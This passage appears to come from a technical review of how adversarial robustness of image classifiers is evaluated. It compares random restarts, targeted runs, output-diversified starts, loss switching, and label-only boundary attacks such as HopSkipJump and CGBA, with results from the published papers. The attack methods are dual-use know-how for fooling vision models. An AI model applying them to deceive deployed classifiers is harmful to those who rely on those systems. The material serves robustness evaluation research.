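A defence proposed the following year in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) behaved very differently. It trains networks to give similar logits to pairs of images. Adversarial logit pairing matches a clean image with its adversarial version, while clean logit pairing uses two clean images, which makes training take much less computation. Kannan and colleagues reported that the clean version was competitive with adversarial training on two datasets, and that the adversarial version raised accuracy under white-box PGD on ImageNet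 from 1.5% to 27.9%. Logit squeezing, a related method that also takes little computation, penalises large logits.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, retested these methods with much more thorough versions of PGD. On MNIST, they used 1,000 random test images and a budget of 76.5 levels out of 255 (0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1). They started with the default attack, which takes 40 steps of 2.55 levels from one random start. After searching for better settings, they used 200 steps of 50 levels, first from one start and then from 10,000.

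| Training method (MNIST) | Default PGD, one start | Tuned PGD, one start | Tuned PGD, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, alone | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |

Restarts account for only about half of the fall in robust accuracy from 70.6% to 5.0% for logit squeezing. More and larger steps lowered it by 31.6 percentage points, and restarts lowered it by another 34. For clean logit pairing, the improved steps lowered robust accuracy more than the restarts did.

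Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found that these methods could produce surfaces with many local maxima. For the network trained with clean logit pairing, they also recorded the final losses of 10,000 attack runs on single images. With ten classes, a loss above 2.30 guarantees an error, because the correct class then has a probability below 0.1 and some other class must have more. For some images, only a few of the starts led to a loss that high. An evaluator who runs the attack only once on such an image will probably count it as robust.

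The figures for logit squeezing also suggest that p varied a lot between images. The network classified 98.8% of the clean images correctly and 39.0% after one run of the tuned attack, so the average p was about 0.6. If p had been 0.6 for every image, ten starts would have left about 0.01% of the images correctly classified, but 5% remained after 10,000 starts. Most images must have been easy to attack from a random start, and the rest had very small basins or none.

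Restarts also lowered the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy from 92.7% to 88.0%, a modest fall for 10,000 times the computation. This is compatible with the clustered losses that Mądry and colleagues found, because a small difference in loss can change how the network classifies a borderline image.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 16 levels, Mosbach and colleagues lowered robust accuracy more by improving the attack's steps than by adding starts. Better steps lowered the accuracy of logit squeezing from 27.0% to 7.0%, and 100 starts lowered it further to 1.7%. The same two changes lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy from 16.0% to 7.6% and then to 6.7%. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, they lowered the accuracy of an adversarial logit pairing model released by Kannan and colleagues from 31.8% to 10.0% and then to 3.6%.

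Mosbach and colleagues concluded that clean logit pairing and logit squeezing gave no real robustness. Adversarial logit pairing slightly outperformed adversarial training in some of their MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests, but they couldn't tell whether this was a real gain or an effect of a distorted loss surface.

### How AutoAttack searches

By 2020, researchers knew that PGD could produce very different results depending on its settings. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack so that evaluators wouldn't have to tune an attack for each defence. RobustBench, the best-known public ranking of robust models, uses AutoAttack.

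AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if four attacks all fail on it:

- Auto-PGD (APGD) on the cross-entropy loss runs once, with no restarts.
- Targeted APGD runs nine times, each time towards a different wrong class. It uses the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image.
- Targeted FAB, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, also runs against nine classes.
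- Square Attack runs once, with 5,000 queries. It searches at random using only the class scores, so it can work when gradients are useless.

The gradient attacks take 100 steps per run. APGD begins from a random point with a step of 2ε, the full width of the ball. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving the step, it continues from the best point it has found. Croce and Hein call this a restart too, but it is part of the same run and involves no new random draw. The large early steps let one run explore much of the ball, so they partly replace random restarts.

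Targeted APGD uses a loss that doesn't change when someone multiplies all the logits by a constant, a trick that can make the gradient of cross-entropy vanish. The untargeted form is called the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = −(Z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit).

If the logits are 10, 8 and 5 and the first class is correct, the DLR is −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives −200/500, which is still −0.4. The targeted form replaces the largest other logit with the target class's logit and adjusts the divisor.

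Croce and Hein compared random restarts with targeting different classes and chose targeting. They ran the untargeted attacks with five random restarts and the targeted attacks once for each of nine classes. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeting gave lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases for APGD with the DLR loss and in 29 of 32 for FAB. For one CIFAR-10 model, targeting lowered robust accuracy under APGD from 48.41% to 35.93%. On MNIST, random restarts usually did better. The comparison favours targeting somewhat, because nine runs take more compute than five. The number of restarts in AutoAttack is easy to misread, because the paper's introduction mentions five for each gradient attack, while the section that defines the ensemble gives the numbers listed above.

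Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the model's original paper, and for 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points. For the remaining model, robust accuracy was 52.84% under AutoAttack and 52.81% in the original evaluation, which used a form of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each, or 36,000 steps per image. The large number of restarts gave almost the same result as AutoAttack's more varied set of attacks, but took much more computation.

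### Which parts of AutoAttack are redundant?

On many models, targeted APGD alone lowers accuracy almost as much as all four attacks together. For the most robust CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein tested at a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 59.54% under targeted APGD and 59.53% under all four attacks.

More recent models show the same pattern. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) measured 67.29% robust accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network under targeted APGD alone. When they added one of five untargeted versions, they measured between 67.25% and 67.31%. Adding an attack can't raise robust accuracy if the other runs stay the same, so the figures above 67.29% probably reflect different random draws. Any gain from the untargeted attack was about as small as that variation.

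The targeted attack took 1,938 seconds. One untargeted run with the DLR loss took 276 seconds and left accuracy at 68.23%, about one percentage point higher than the targeted attack did. Al-Najjar and Jelasity gave the untargeted attack a better start and reduced accuracy to 67.44% in about the same time. Their attack initialised the search with cross-entropy and a few steps away from a low-scoring class, then switched to DLR. The next section covers chosen starts like this one and output-diversified starts.

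A component of an attack ensemble that adds nothing on one model may be essential on another. Against one defence in Croce and Hein's tests, targeted FAB found no adversarial examples and left accuracy at 79.28%, while targeted APGD reduced it to 32.34%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%, and the full ensemble to 18.50%. An evaluator who had dropped Square Attack to save time would have substantially overestimated that model's robustness.

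Adding still more attacks usually makes little difference on strong models. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) reports that an ensemble that grew to 17 attacks lowered robust accuracy on the top-ranked CIFAR-10 models by at most 0.99 percentage points compared with AutoAttack.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, used an algorithm to divide a fixed amount of computation between attacks, targets and random restarts. At each stage, the algorithm added whatever gave the largest improvement per unit of computation across 17 training models. For ℓ∞ attacks with a total of 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, it allocated 8,700 to random restarts and only 100 to targeted runs. For ℓ2 attacks, it allocated 4,000 to restarts and 4,700 to targeted runs.

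Scionis and colleagues used different attacks from Croce and Hein, so their ℓ∞ result does not necessarily contradict Croce and Hein's preference for targets. They used methods that search for the smallest successful perturbation and judged them over a range of budgets. By this measure, the resulting ℓ∞ ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models that the algorithm had not used. The choice between a new target and a new random start therefore depends on the norm and on the attacks already in the ensemble.

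These tests also show roughly how much defences have improved. The 59.53% from 2020 was the best result at 8/255 among the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested. In 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity measured about 70.7% at the same budget for a larger network published in 2023. They used targeted APGD, alone and with an untargeted attack, so the full AutoAttack figure could be slightly lower. Neither study was designed to find the highest score, and other models may score higher.

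### How to count and report restarts

"Ten restarts" can mean ten runs in total or one run followed by ten more. Mosbach and colleagues describe their single-run attack as having one restart, and Al-Najjar and Jelasity use the word the same way. Reporting the total number of starts, and whether one of them was the clean image, is clearer.

The evaluator should count an image as robust only if every start fails. Averaging over the starts can overstate robustness. If p were 0.4 for every image, four separate runs would give an average robust accuracy of 60%, but only 13% of the images would withstand all four. To save time, the evaluator can drop each image once an attack on it succeeds. With 100 such images, four rounds would then take about 218 attacks on average instead of 400.

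This rule is unsuitable for models that behave randomly. A model that randomly misclassifies a given unaltered image 5% of the time has a 64% chance of making at least one error in 20 attempts. For randomised defences, Croce and Hein averaged the gradient over 20 computations at each step of APGD and reported average results over five runs.

The number of starts also means little without the number and size of the steps. Ten runs of 20 steps use as much computation as one run of 200, but they try more starting points and follow each for fewer steps. Scionis and colleagues count every forward and backward pass through the model, so 100 steps of PGD count as 200 passes. The same count can be used to compare long runs, restarts and extra targets.

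Restarts can't fix a badly configured attack. If every run stops too early, or returns its last point instead of its best one, additional runs will have the same fault. The evaluator therefore has to check each run for the faults that Pintor and colleagues described.

A plot of robust accuracy against the number of starts is more informative than a single number. If the curve is still falling at the last start, the reported robust accuracy is too high. If it has been flat over many starts, more starts of the same kind probably won't lower it much, but adversarial examples with very small basins may remain.

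## Can a starting point be chosen better than at random?

Extra starting points help only if they lead the attack to different places. Tashiro, Song and Ermon argue in *Output Diversified Initialization for Adversarial Attacks* (2020) that starting points drawn uniformly at random from the allowed region often fail to do this, because images with quite different pixels can have almost the same class scores. They expect this to be especially common in adversarially trained networks, because the training makes the scores insensitive to small changes in the input.

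They measured the effect on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255. For 100 test images, they compared ten uniform random starts in pairs. The average ℓ2 distance between two starts was 1.42 in pixel values, about what would be expected by chance for a box of this size, but only 0.38 in logits. The gradients at two starts had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, so most runs began by moving in nearly the same direction. In a test on a single image with 100 uniform starts, the starting losses were close together, and the network still classified the image correctly after most runs.

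### The start, the loss and the target class

In a hypothetical example, an image has one pixel, and the perturbation δ runs from −1 to 1 in units of the budget. The correct class, A, always scores 1. Class B scores 0.8 + 0.1δ, and class C scores 0.5 − 0.6δ. B is the runner-up on the clean image but never scores above 0.9, while C overtakes A once δ falls below about −0.83.

The untargeted margin loss depends only on the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. At δ = 0 the highest-scoring wrong class is B, so an attack that starts there raises B's score, moves right and fails. Class C scores higher than B only when δ is below about −0.43, so a uniform random start leads the attack to C about 29% of the time.

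An attack that targets C moves left and succeeds from any start. An untargeted attack with the cross-entropy loss also succeeds from any start, because cross-entropy depends on both wrong classes' scores and C's score changes six times as fast as B's. Changing the loss can thus have the same effect as changing the start. An experiment that changes both at once can't show which of them helped.

### Starting from different scores

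Tashiro and colleagues call their method output-diversified initialisation (ODI). It looks for starts with different class scores:

1. Draw a uniform random perturbation within the budget.
2. Draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for each of the k classes.
3. Take a few gradient steps that raise the weighted sum of the logits, w₁Z₁(x + δ) + w₂Z₂(x + δ) + … + wₖZₖ(x + δ), and project back into the allowed region after each step.
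4. Run PGD, or another gradient attack, from the resulting point.
5. Draw a new perturbation and new weights for the next restart.

For an ℓ∞ budget, the steps in stage 3 are sign steps, as in PGD. Tashiro and colleagues normally took two steps of size ε. Two steps can cross the whole box, so if the gradient's signs stay the same, the attack begins at a corner. In the three-class example, half of all random weightings lead to the left-hand end, so the chance of success per start rises from 29% to 50%.

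ODI draws its weights without regard to the correct label, so some draws raise the score of the correct class and give the attack a worse start than a uniform draw would. In a test on 10,000 images, robust accuracy was higher after one ODI start than after one uniform start, but ODI soon became more effective than uniform starts as the number of restarts grew.

On the network described above, ODI increased the average logit distance between starts from 0.38 to 6.41 and lowered the similarity of their gradients from 0.90 to 0.67. Much of this diversity disappeared during the attack. The final images were 1.09 apart in logits, compared with 0.57 after uniform starts.

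Tashiro and colleagues then attacked six published CIFAR-10 defences. They used the margin loss and 20 PGD steps per run for both kinds of start.

| Defence | One uniform start | 20 uniform starts | 20 ODI starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAT | 62.63% | 61.93% | 57.43% |
| RST | 61.17% | 60.77% | 59.93% |
| Feature scattering | 59.69% | 56.49% | 39.52% |
| Metric learning | 50.57% | 49.91% | 47.64% |
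| Free adversarial training | 47.19% | 46.39% | 44.20% |
| YOPO | 47.70% | 47.07% | 45.09% |

Using 20 uniform starts instead of one took 20 times the computation and lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 percentage points. Replacing them with 20 ODI starts lowered it by a further 0.8 to 17 points and added only two steps to each run.

In these tests, the gain probably came from the choice of start rather than the two extra steps. When Tashiro and colleagues varied the number of ODI steps from two to sixteen on the network they had trained themselves, average robust accuracy stayed between about 44.4% and 44.5%.

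The gain from ODI was smaller on some other models. With 20 starts, ODI lowered robust accuracy from 46.03% to 44.32% on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, but only from 90.31% to 90.06% on an MNIST network. Tashiro and colleagues suggest that the MNIST network is closer to linear, so starting points with different pixels already produce different scores.

ODI can also make an attack worse. Combining it with the Carlini-Wagner attack shortened the average perturbation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but lengthened it on MNIST, where the average ℓ2 length for targeted attacks rose from 2.96 to 3.40. The ODI paper suggests gradient masking as a possible cause, since ODI relies on gradients to find its starting points.

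### A different target for each restart

Multi-targeted PGD, which Gowal and colleagues proposed in 2019, aims each restart at a different wrong class. Each run maximises the target class's logit minus the correct class's logit. In the three-class example, the run targeting B would fail and the run targeting C would succeed. With 1,000 classes, targeting every wrong class takes 999 runs, so attackers often try only the wrong classes that score highest on the clean image, as AutoAttack does.

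The target affects every step of a multi-targeted PGD run, so the method changes the loss as well as the initial direction. It can still be compared with random restarts given the same amount of computation. Tashiro and colleagues cite results from Gowal and colleagues for two CIFAR-10 networks, with 180 runs of 1,000 steps per image. Multi-targeted PGD gave robust accuracies of 44.03% and 53.07%, compared with 44.51% and 53.70% for a carefully tuned PGD attack with the same number of steps. On MNIST, with 1.8 million steps per image, the multi-targeted attack did slightly worse, giving a robust accuracy of 88.36%, compared with 88.21% for tuned PGD.

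ODI came close to these CIFAR-10 results with much less computation. With 440 steps per image, including those used to find the starts, it gave 44.32% and 53.26%. A tuned version with 3,200 steps gave 43.99% and 53.01%, slightly below the multi-targeted results. Tashiro and colleagues describe this version as 50 times faster, but they also replaced the fixed step size with a decreasing one, so not all of the saving is due to the starts.

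Using targets helped less in a test with a smaller budget. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) gave every attack the margin loss and five runs of 100 steps. On three of four CIFAR-10 defences, multi-targeted PGD with three target classes was within about 0.2 percentage points of ordinary PGD. On the fourth, which uses feature scattering, it lowered robust accuracy from 52.98% to 50.92%, while ODI, with ten extra steps per run, lowered it to 38.56%. Three targets may be too few, because they leave out six of the nine wrong classes.

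### Guiding the early steps

A targeted attack needs a separate run for each class. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, tried to get a similar benefit from a single run. Their Guided Adversarial Margin Attack (GAMA) maximises

max over j ≠ y of pⱼ(x + δ) − p_y(x + δ) + λ‖p(x + δ) − p(x)‖₂²,

where p is the list of class probabilities. The first two terms are a margin, computed from probabilities instead of logits. The last term grows as the probabilities move away from those of the clean image, whichever classes are involved. In the main version of the attack, λ starts at 50 and falls steadily to zero over the first 25 of 100 steps. After that, the attack maximises only the margin.

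The gradient of the guiding term weights each class by 2λ times the change in its probability so far. If λ is 50 and one wrong class has risen from 0.05 to 0.15 while another has risen from 0.10 to 0.11, their weights are 10 and 1. A class in the margin has a weight of 1 or −1, so the guiding term can dominate the early steps. The attack tends to continue in whatever direction has already changed the probabilities most, which Sriramanan and colleagues compare to momentum.

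GAMA also begins at a random corner of the box, with each pixel value raised or lowered by the full budget. Sriramanan and colleagues chose corners because they expected the gradient to be more reliable farther from the clean image, and corners are farther from it than most uniform draws.

On all ten CIFAR-10 defences tested, the PGD version of GAMA gave a lower robust accuracy in a single run of 100 steps than PGD, two versions of APGD and FAB. It beat FAB by 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points, and FAB took about six times as long.

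An ablation that changed the attack one part at a time shows that most of the gain over PGD came from the margin. On one of the networks, with 100 steps and a single run, robust accuracy was 55.61% under PGD with cross-entropy, 54.19% with a margin on the logits and 53.94% with a margin on the probabilities. The guiding term lowered it to 53.73%, and the full attack lowered it to 53.29%. Switching from cross-entropy to the probability margin therefore accounts for 1.67 percentage points of the total drop of 2.32.

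That leaves 0.65 points for the guiding term, its gradual removal and the corner start, and even this gain depended on a long run. In a ten-step version with λ held constant, robust accuracy was 54.87% with the probability margin alone and 54.95% with the PGD version of GAMA.

Sriramanan and colleagues also compared targets with random restarts inside GAMA, using the guiding term in both versions. Replacing five random restarts with runs aimed at the five highest-scoring wrong classes lowered robust accuracy on all ten defences by 0.08 to 0.40 percentage points, a small but consistent advantage for targets.

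### Switching losses during a run

An attacker can also use one loss to find a starting point for another. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) divide a run into equal stages, each with its own loss, and start each later stage where the previous one ended. They describe this as a more complicated form of initialisation. Al-Najjar and Jelasity's faster version of APGD works in a similar way.

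Antoniou and colleagues tested the idea on 25 defended networks, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. In the main comparison, every attack started from the clean image and took 100 steps of the same size, so neither random starts nor extra computation could affect the result. On all 25 networks, fifty steps with cross-entropy followed by fifty with DLR gave a lower robust accuracy than 100 steps with either loss alone. Robust accuracy was on average 1.39 percentage points lower than with the better single loss on CIFAR-10, and 2.29 points lower on ImageNet.

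Switching from the logit margin to DLR made almost no difference. DLR is a rescaled margin, so the two losses lead the search in similar directions. The benefit seems to come from combining two losses that behave differently, not merely from dividing the run into stages. The first stage both chooses a starting point and changes the loss, so this experiment can't separate the two effects.

Step sizes also matter. On one CIFAR-10 network, an attack using three losses in succession gave a robust accuracy of 50.27% with a fixed step size and 49.88% with GAMA's decreasing steps, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between two published attacks can come from their step sizes alone. With the same decreasing steps, the three-loss attack did better than GAMA on 11 of 15 CIFAR-10 networks and tied on two. The two attacks were within 0.2 points of each other on every network but one, where the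 gap was 1.10 points.

### Starting closer as the search improves

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes FAB, the attack in AutoAttack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Like DeepFool, FAB repeatedly moves towards the nearest boundary of a linear approximation of the network, but it also pulls each step slightly back towards the base input. When the label changes, FAB records the size of the perturbation, moves a tenth of the way back to the base input and continues.

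FAB starts its first run at the base input. It starts each later run at a random point whose distance from the base input is half the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation found so far. For example, if that perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 0.8, the next run starts 0.4 away. Until FAB finds a perturbation within the given budget, the distance is half the budget. This keeps each new start inside the region where any better adversarial example must lie.

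Croce and Hein tested FAB on six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, at five budgets for each norm. The table gives average robust accuracies.

| Norm | PGD, 100 starts | FAB, 10 starts | FAB, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 46.07% | 46.18% | 45.47% |
| ℓ2 | 44.94% | 36.41% | 35.57% |

For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, FAB with ten starts took 1,209 seconds per network, and PGD with 100 starts took 31,900. FAB was faster partly because it is a smallest-change attack, so one run gives the robust accuracy at all five budgets, whereas PGD needs a separate run for each. On Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, PGD did better than FAB when both had ten starts. Robust accuracy was 26.91% under PGD and 27.83% under FAB for ℓ∞, and 31.75% and 33.24% for ℓ2.

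These results don't show how much the half-distance rule contributes. Croce and Hein compared FAB with DeepFool and added the pull towards the base input, the backward move and the restarts in different combinations. Each addition helped, but the comparison didn't include other starting distances.

FAB can make a special starting point unnecessary because it targets the class with the nearest boundary. In the three-class example, B trails A by 0.2 but gains 0.1 per unit of δ, so its boundary is 2 units away, outside the budget. C trails by 0.5 but gains 0.6 per unit, so its boundary is 0.83 units away. FAB would target C and succeed from the clean image.

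FAB is also unaffected by the scale of the logits. On one CIFAR-10 network, PGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 90.2%, while FAB reduced it to 0.3%. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by a million, PGD reduced robust accuracy to 12.9%, and to 2.5% with larger steps. PGD had failed mainly because of its loss function, so a better starting point would probably not have helped.

### Learning which directions work

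ODI draws its directions the same way for every model. Liu and colleagues tested whether some directions work better than others on a particular model. They ran ODI against 11 defended networks with 50 restarts and recorded the class weights whenever an attack succeeded. If all directions were equally useful, the weights for each class would average about zero.

The averages were not zero, and the pattern differed between models. For some networks, successful directions tended to lower the correct class's score and raise the score of the wrong class the network eventually chose. For others, they raised both scores, or raised the correct class's score and lowered the wrong one's. Liu and colleagues suspect that gradient masking causes the last two patterns.

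Their Adaptive Auto Attack uses this information in later restarts. The first run on each image uses random weights, as in ODI. To choose starting points for the images on which it has not yet succeeded, the attack adds up the weights from all the successful runs, class by class, and keeps only the sign of each total. For the next restart, it draws the weight of the correct class from −0.5 to 0.1 if that class's sign is negative, and from −0.1 to 0.5 if it is positive. One randomly chosen wrong class gets −0.8 or 0.8, according to its sign, and the remaining weights stay random.

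Liu and colleagues tested the learned directions against random directions and against the learned directions reversed. They ran each version five times, with each run using ten steps to find a starting point and 30 steps to attack. The table gives robust accuracy on five of the 11 CIFAR-10 defences they tested.

| Defence | Reversed directions | Random directions (ODI) | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
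| HYDRA | 57.47% | 57.36% | 57.26% |
| Pre-training | 55.48% | 55.11% | 54.96% |
| Feature scattering | 40.90% | 38.68% | 38.29% |
| Interpolation | 55.47% | 42.52% | 40.01% |
| Regularization | 24.82% | 9.99% | 7.75% |

The versions differ only in the direction of the start, so this comparison tests its effect directly. On seven of the 11 defences, learned directions lowered robust accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points compared with random ones. On the other four, they lowered it by 0.4 to 2.5 points, and reversing them made the attack up to 15 points weaker than ODI. Ordinary PGD also makes these four defences look much more robust than they are. In a separate test with 100 steps per image, PGD left robust accuracy at 52.77% on the "Regularization" defence, while AutoAttack reduced it to 1.35%.

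The complete attack also makes a change unrelated to the starting point. At each restart, it drops a growing share of the images with the lowest loss, which are probably the hardest to attack, and spends more steps on the rest. Across nearly 50 defended networks, it always gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack, by about 0.1 percentage points on average, with about a tenth as many forward passes and a fifth as many backward passes.

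Liu and colleagues also added the parts of their attack one at a time, with five runs of 100 attack steps per image. On the feature-scattering defence, robust accuracy was 52.98% under PGD with uniform starts, 38.56% with ODI and 37.92% with learned directions. Dropping the hardest images then lowered it to 36.75%. On the other three defences in that test, ODI again produced most of the gain over PGD, and learned directions lowered robust accuracy by at most another 0.15 percentage points.

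## Where does an attack start when it can see only the predicted label?

A label-only attacker usually learns nothing from a small step away from the base input. In the earlier linear example, where the label is "positive" if 2a − b + c exceeds 0, the base input (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) scores 0.2. Lowering a by 0.01 reduces the score to 0.18, but the attacker still sees "positive", as they would after changing b or c by 0.01.

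At the boundary, the same small changes can change the label. The input (0.15, 0.55, 0.25) scores exactly 0, so its label is "negative". Raising a or c by 0.01 turns the label "positive", while raising b by 0.01 leaves it "negative". These three queries give the signs of all three weights, which is all that FGSM uses. Label-only attacks therefore look for a boundary point before they try to improve the perturbation.

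### Finding a boundary point by halving

An attack that can see only the predicted label usually starts from a misclassified point, according to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The attacker locates the boundary between that point and the base input, then shrinks the perturbation while keeping the wrong label. In an untargeted attack, the starting point can be random noise or a photograph of another class.

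A targeted attack usually starts from a photograph of the target class. According to *Copy and Paste* (Diehl, Brunner and Knoll, 2019), searching for the target class from the base image is unreliable and can take many queries. A photograph of the target class has the right label from the beginning, but it is a long way from the base image.

The attacker finds a boundary point by querying mixtures of the two images, x + t(z − x), where x is the base image, z is the starting image and t runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the images are 100 apart in ℓ2 distance and the label changes at t = 0.62. The attacker always queries the midpoint of the remaining interval.

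| Query | t | Predicted class | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | base image's class | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | target class | 0.5 and 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | target class | 0.5 and 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | base image's class | 0.5625 and 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.5938 | base image's class | 0.5938 and 0.625 |
| 6 | 0.6094 | base image's class | 0.6094 and 0.625 |
| 7 | 0.6172 | base image's class | 0.6172 and 0.625 |

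The attacker keeps the point at t = 0.625, which is 62.5 from the base image and is the closest point found so far with the target label. The boundary is at most 100/2⁷ ≈ 0.78 closer to the base image. Each further query halves this bound, so it falls below 0.1 after ten queries in total and below 0.001 after 17.

This search finds one crossing on the line, which may not be the nearest. If the model also predicted the target class between t = 0.2 and t = 0.3, the attacker would miss that stretch, because the search discards everything below 0.5 after the first query. The boundary may also be much closer in another direction, so the attack uses most of its queries to change direction.

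### Moving along the boundary

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues does this by a random walk. At each step, it draws a random direction and moves sideways, keeping the same distance from the base image. It then moves slightly towards the base image and queries the model. If the label is still wrong, the attack continues from the new point. Otherwise, it returns to the old point and draws again. Rejected draws bring the image no closer to the base image, which is one reason the cat and dalmatian example took so many queries.

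HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published in 2020, uses its queries to estimate the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Each round works as follows:

1. At the current boundary point, add N small random perturbations z₁, …, z_N and query each result.
2. Set φᵢ to 1 if the result has the wrong label that the attacker wants, and to −1 if it doesn't.
3. Add up φ₁z₁ + … + φ_N z_N. The random parts tend to cancel, while the part that points across the boundary accumulates.
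4. Step in that direction, into the misclassified region.
5. Search by halving along the line back to the base image to find a new boundary point.

*CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) keeps the estimate of the normal but replaces the straight-line search with a search for the next boundary point along a semicircle from the current boundary point to the base image. No point on the semicircle is farther from the base image than the current boundary point, so the perturbation cannot grow. If the boundary is flat, the semicircle crosses it at the boundary point closest to the base image in the semicircle's plane, because an angle inscribed in a semicircle is a right angle.

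Reza and colleagues found that in targeted attacks the target class often occupies a narrow region with a sharply curved boundary, so they built a variant, CGBA-H. It first finds a point on the semicircle that still has the target label, then runs a binary search along the straight line from that point to the base image. In both versions, the number of queries used to estimate the boundary's normal grows with the square root of the round number, from 30 in the first round to 300 in the hundredth.

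On ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, HopSkipJump's median untargeted perturbation had an ℓ2 length of 13.42 after 1,000 queries and 1.79 after 20,000. CGBA reached 6.03 and 0.59 at the same query counts. For scale, changing every value in a 224 by 224 pixel image by 8 on the 0–255 scale gives a length of about 12. Targeted perturbations were much larger, at 64.27 and 7.99 for HopSkipJump and 56.01 and 4.03 for CGBA-H. All the attacks in this comparison began from the same random starts. The targeted perturbations were still much larger after 1,000 queries than after 20,000, so a closer start could save many queries.

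### Choosing the start for a targeted attack

The simplest improvement is to try more than one image of the target class. With one random image, Reza and colleagues reached the boundary in about 20 queries, at a distance of around 85. Choosing the best of 50 images reduced the distance by more than 30 and took about 110 additional queries. From a random start, CGBA-H needed about 1,000 queries to reach a similar distance.

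Fifty separate halving searches would take about 1,000 queries, but an attacker can reject most images with one query each. For each new image, the attacker tests the mixture at the best distance found so far and runs a halving search only if that mixture has the target label. If the images come in random order, about 3.5 of the 49 later ones will set a new best distance on average. At 20 queries per search, this would take about 120 extra queries, close to the reported number.

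An attacker with a large collection of images can also start with the target-class image closest to the base, which it can find without making any queries. Diehl and colleagues compared this baseline with a start that leaves most of the base image unchanged. They used a substitute network to mark the important regions in several target-class photographs, such as an animal's face, and smoothed these marks into patches. They then made 50 candidates by pasting the patches onto the base image at random sizes and positions, and queried them in order of distance until one received the target label, usually within the first ten.

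The pasted image is closer to the base image than a whole photograph of the target class is. It also lets the attack search a smaller space, by changing only the pixels where the pasted image differs from the base. Diehl and colleagues tested both kinds of starting image on 1,000 ImageNet images, using a version of the Boundary Attack that favours smooth perturbations. The table gives the share of targeted attacks that succeeded within each number of queries, including the queries used to find the starting image.

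| Start | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest target-class image | 4% | 9% | 46% | 80% | 5,485 |
| Pasted patches | 29% | 38% | 75% | 90% | 1,541 |
| Pasted patches, attack retuned | 32% | 49% | 86% | 96% | 1,028 |

Changing the start reduced the median by 72%. Retuning the attack to suit the new start brought the total reduction to 81%.

These attacks counted as successful once the ℓ2 distance fell below 25.89, the distance produced by changing every value by 0.05. A patch can meet this limit and still be easy to see. For example, changing every value in a 29-by-29-pixel square by half the full range gives a distance of about 25.1. Some of the pasted images met the limit before the attack began, including one with a snake that took a single query. Diehl and colleagues argue that an image that visibly contains both a car and a dog shouldn't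 count as adversarial, so part of the measured gain reflects a weakness of the test.

The substitute network may also have helped. Diehl and colleagues acknowledge that the marks it produces are specific to it, which makes the method partly a transfer attack, although they expected the smoothing to reduce this dependence. The substitute and the target were both Inception models, so the test didn't show how well the patches work on very different networks. Other attackers go further and use the output of a transfer attack as their starting point.

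Swaminathan and Akgün (2025), in *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings*, start from a complete photograph of the target class but preserve its edges. (They call this photograph the "target image", which is Brendel and colleagues' term for the base image.) Their method, Targeted Edge-informed Attack (TEA), finds the outlines of objects with a standard filter, then moves the smoother areas towards the base image for as long as the classifier still predicts the target label. When this fails, TEA makes the same kind of change in random square patches until it has failed 25 times in a row. CGBA-H then continues from the result.

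On ResNet-50, the edge-preserving stage lasted about 600 queries on average. At that point, TEA's median distance was 45.6, compared with 66.8 for CGBA-H from the unmodified photograph and 61.2 for AHA, an attack that uses the results of past queries to choose new ones. Swaminathan and Akgün didn't compare TEA with choosing the best of several photographs. Reza and colleagues found that this simpler method reached a distance of about 55 after roughly 130 queries. TEA's median was 59.7 after 200, but the image pairs were different, so these results don't show which method is faster. An attacker could also combine the two by choosing a close photograph and then preserving its edges.

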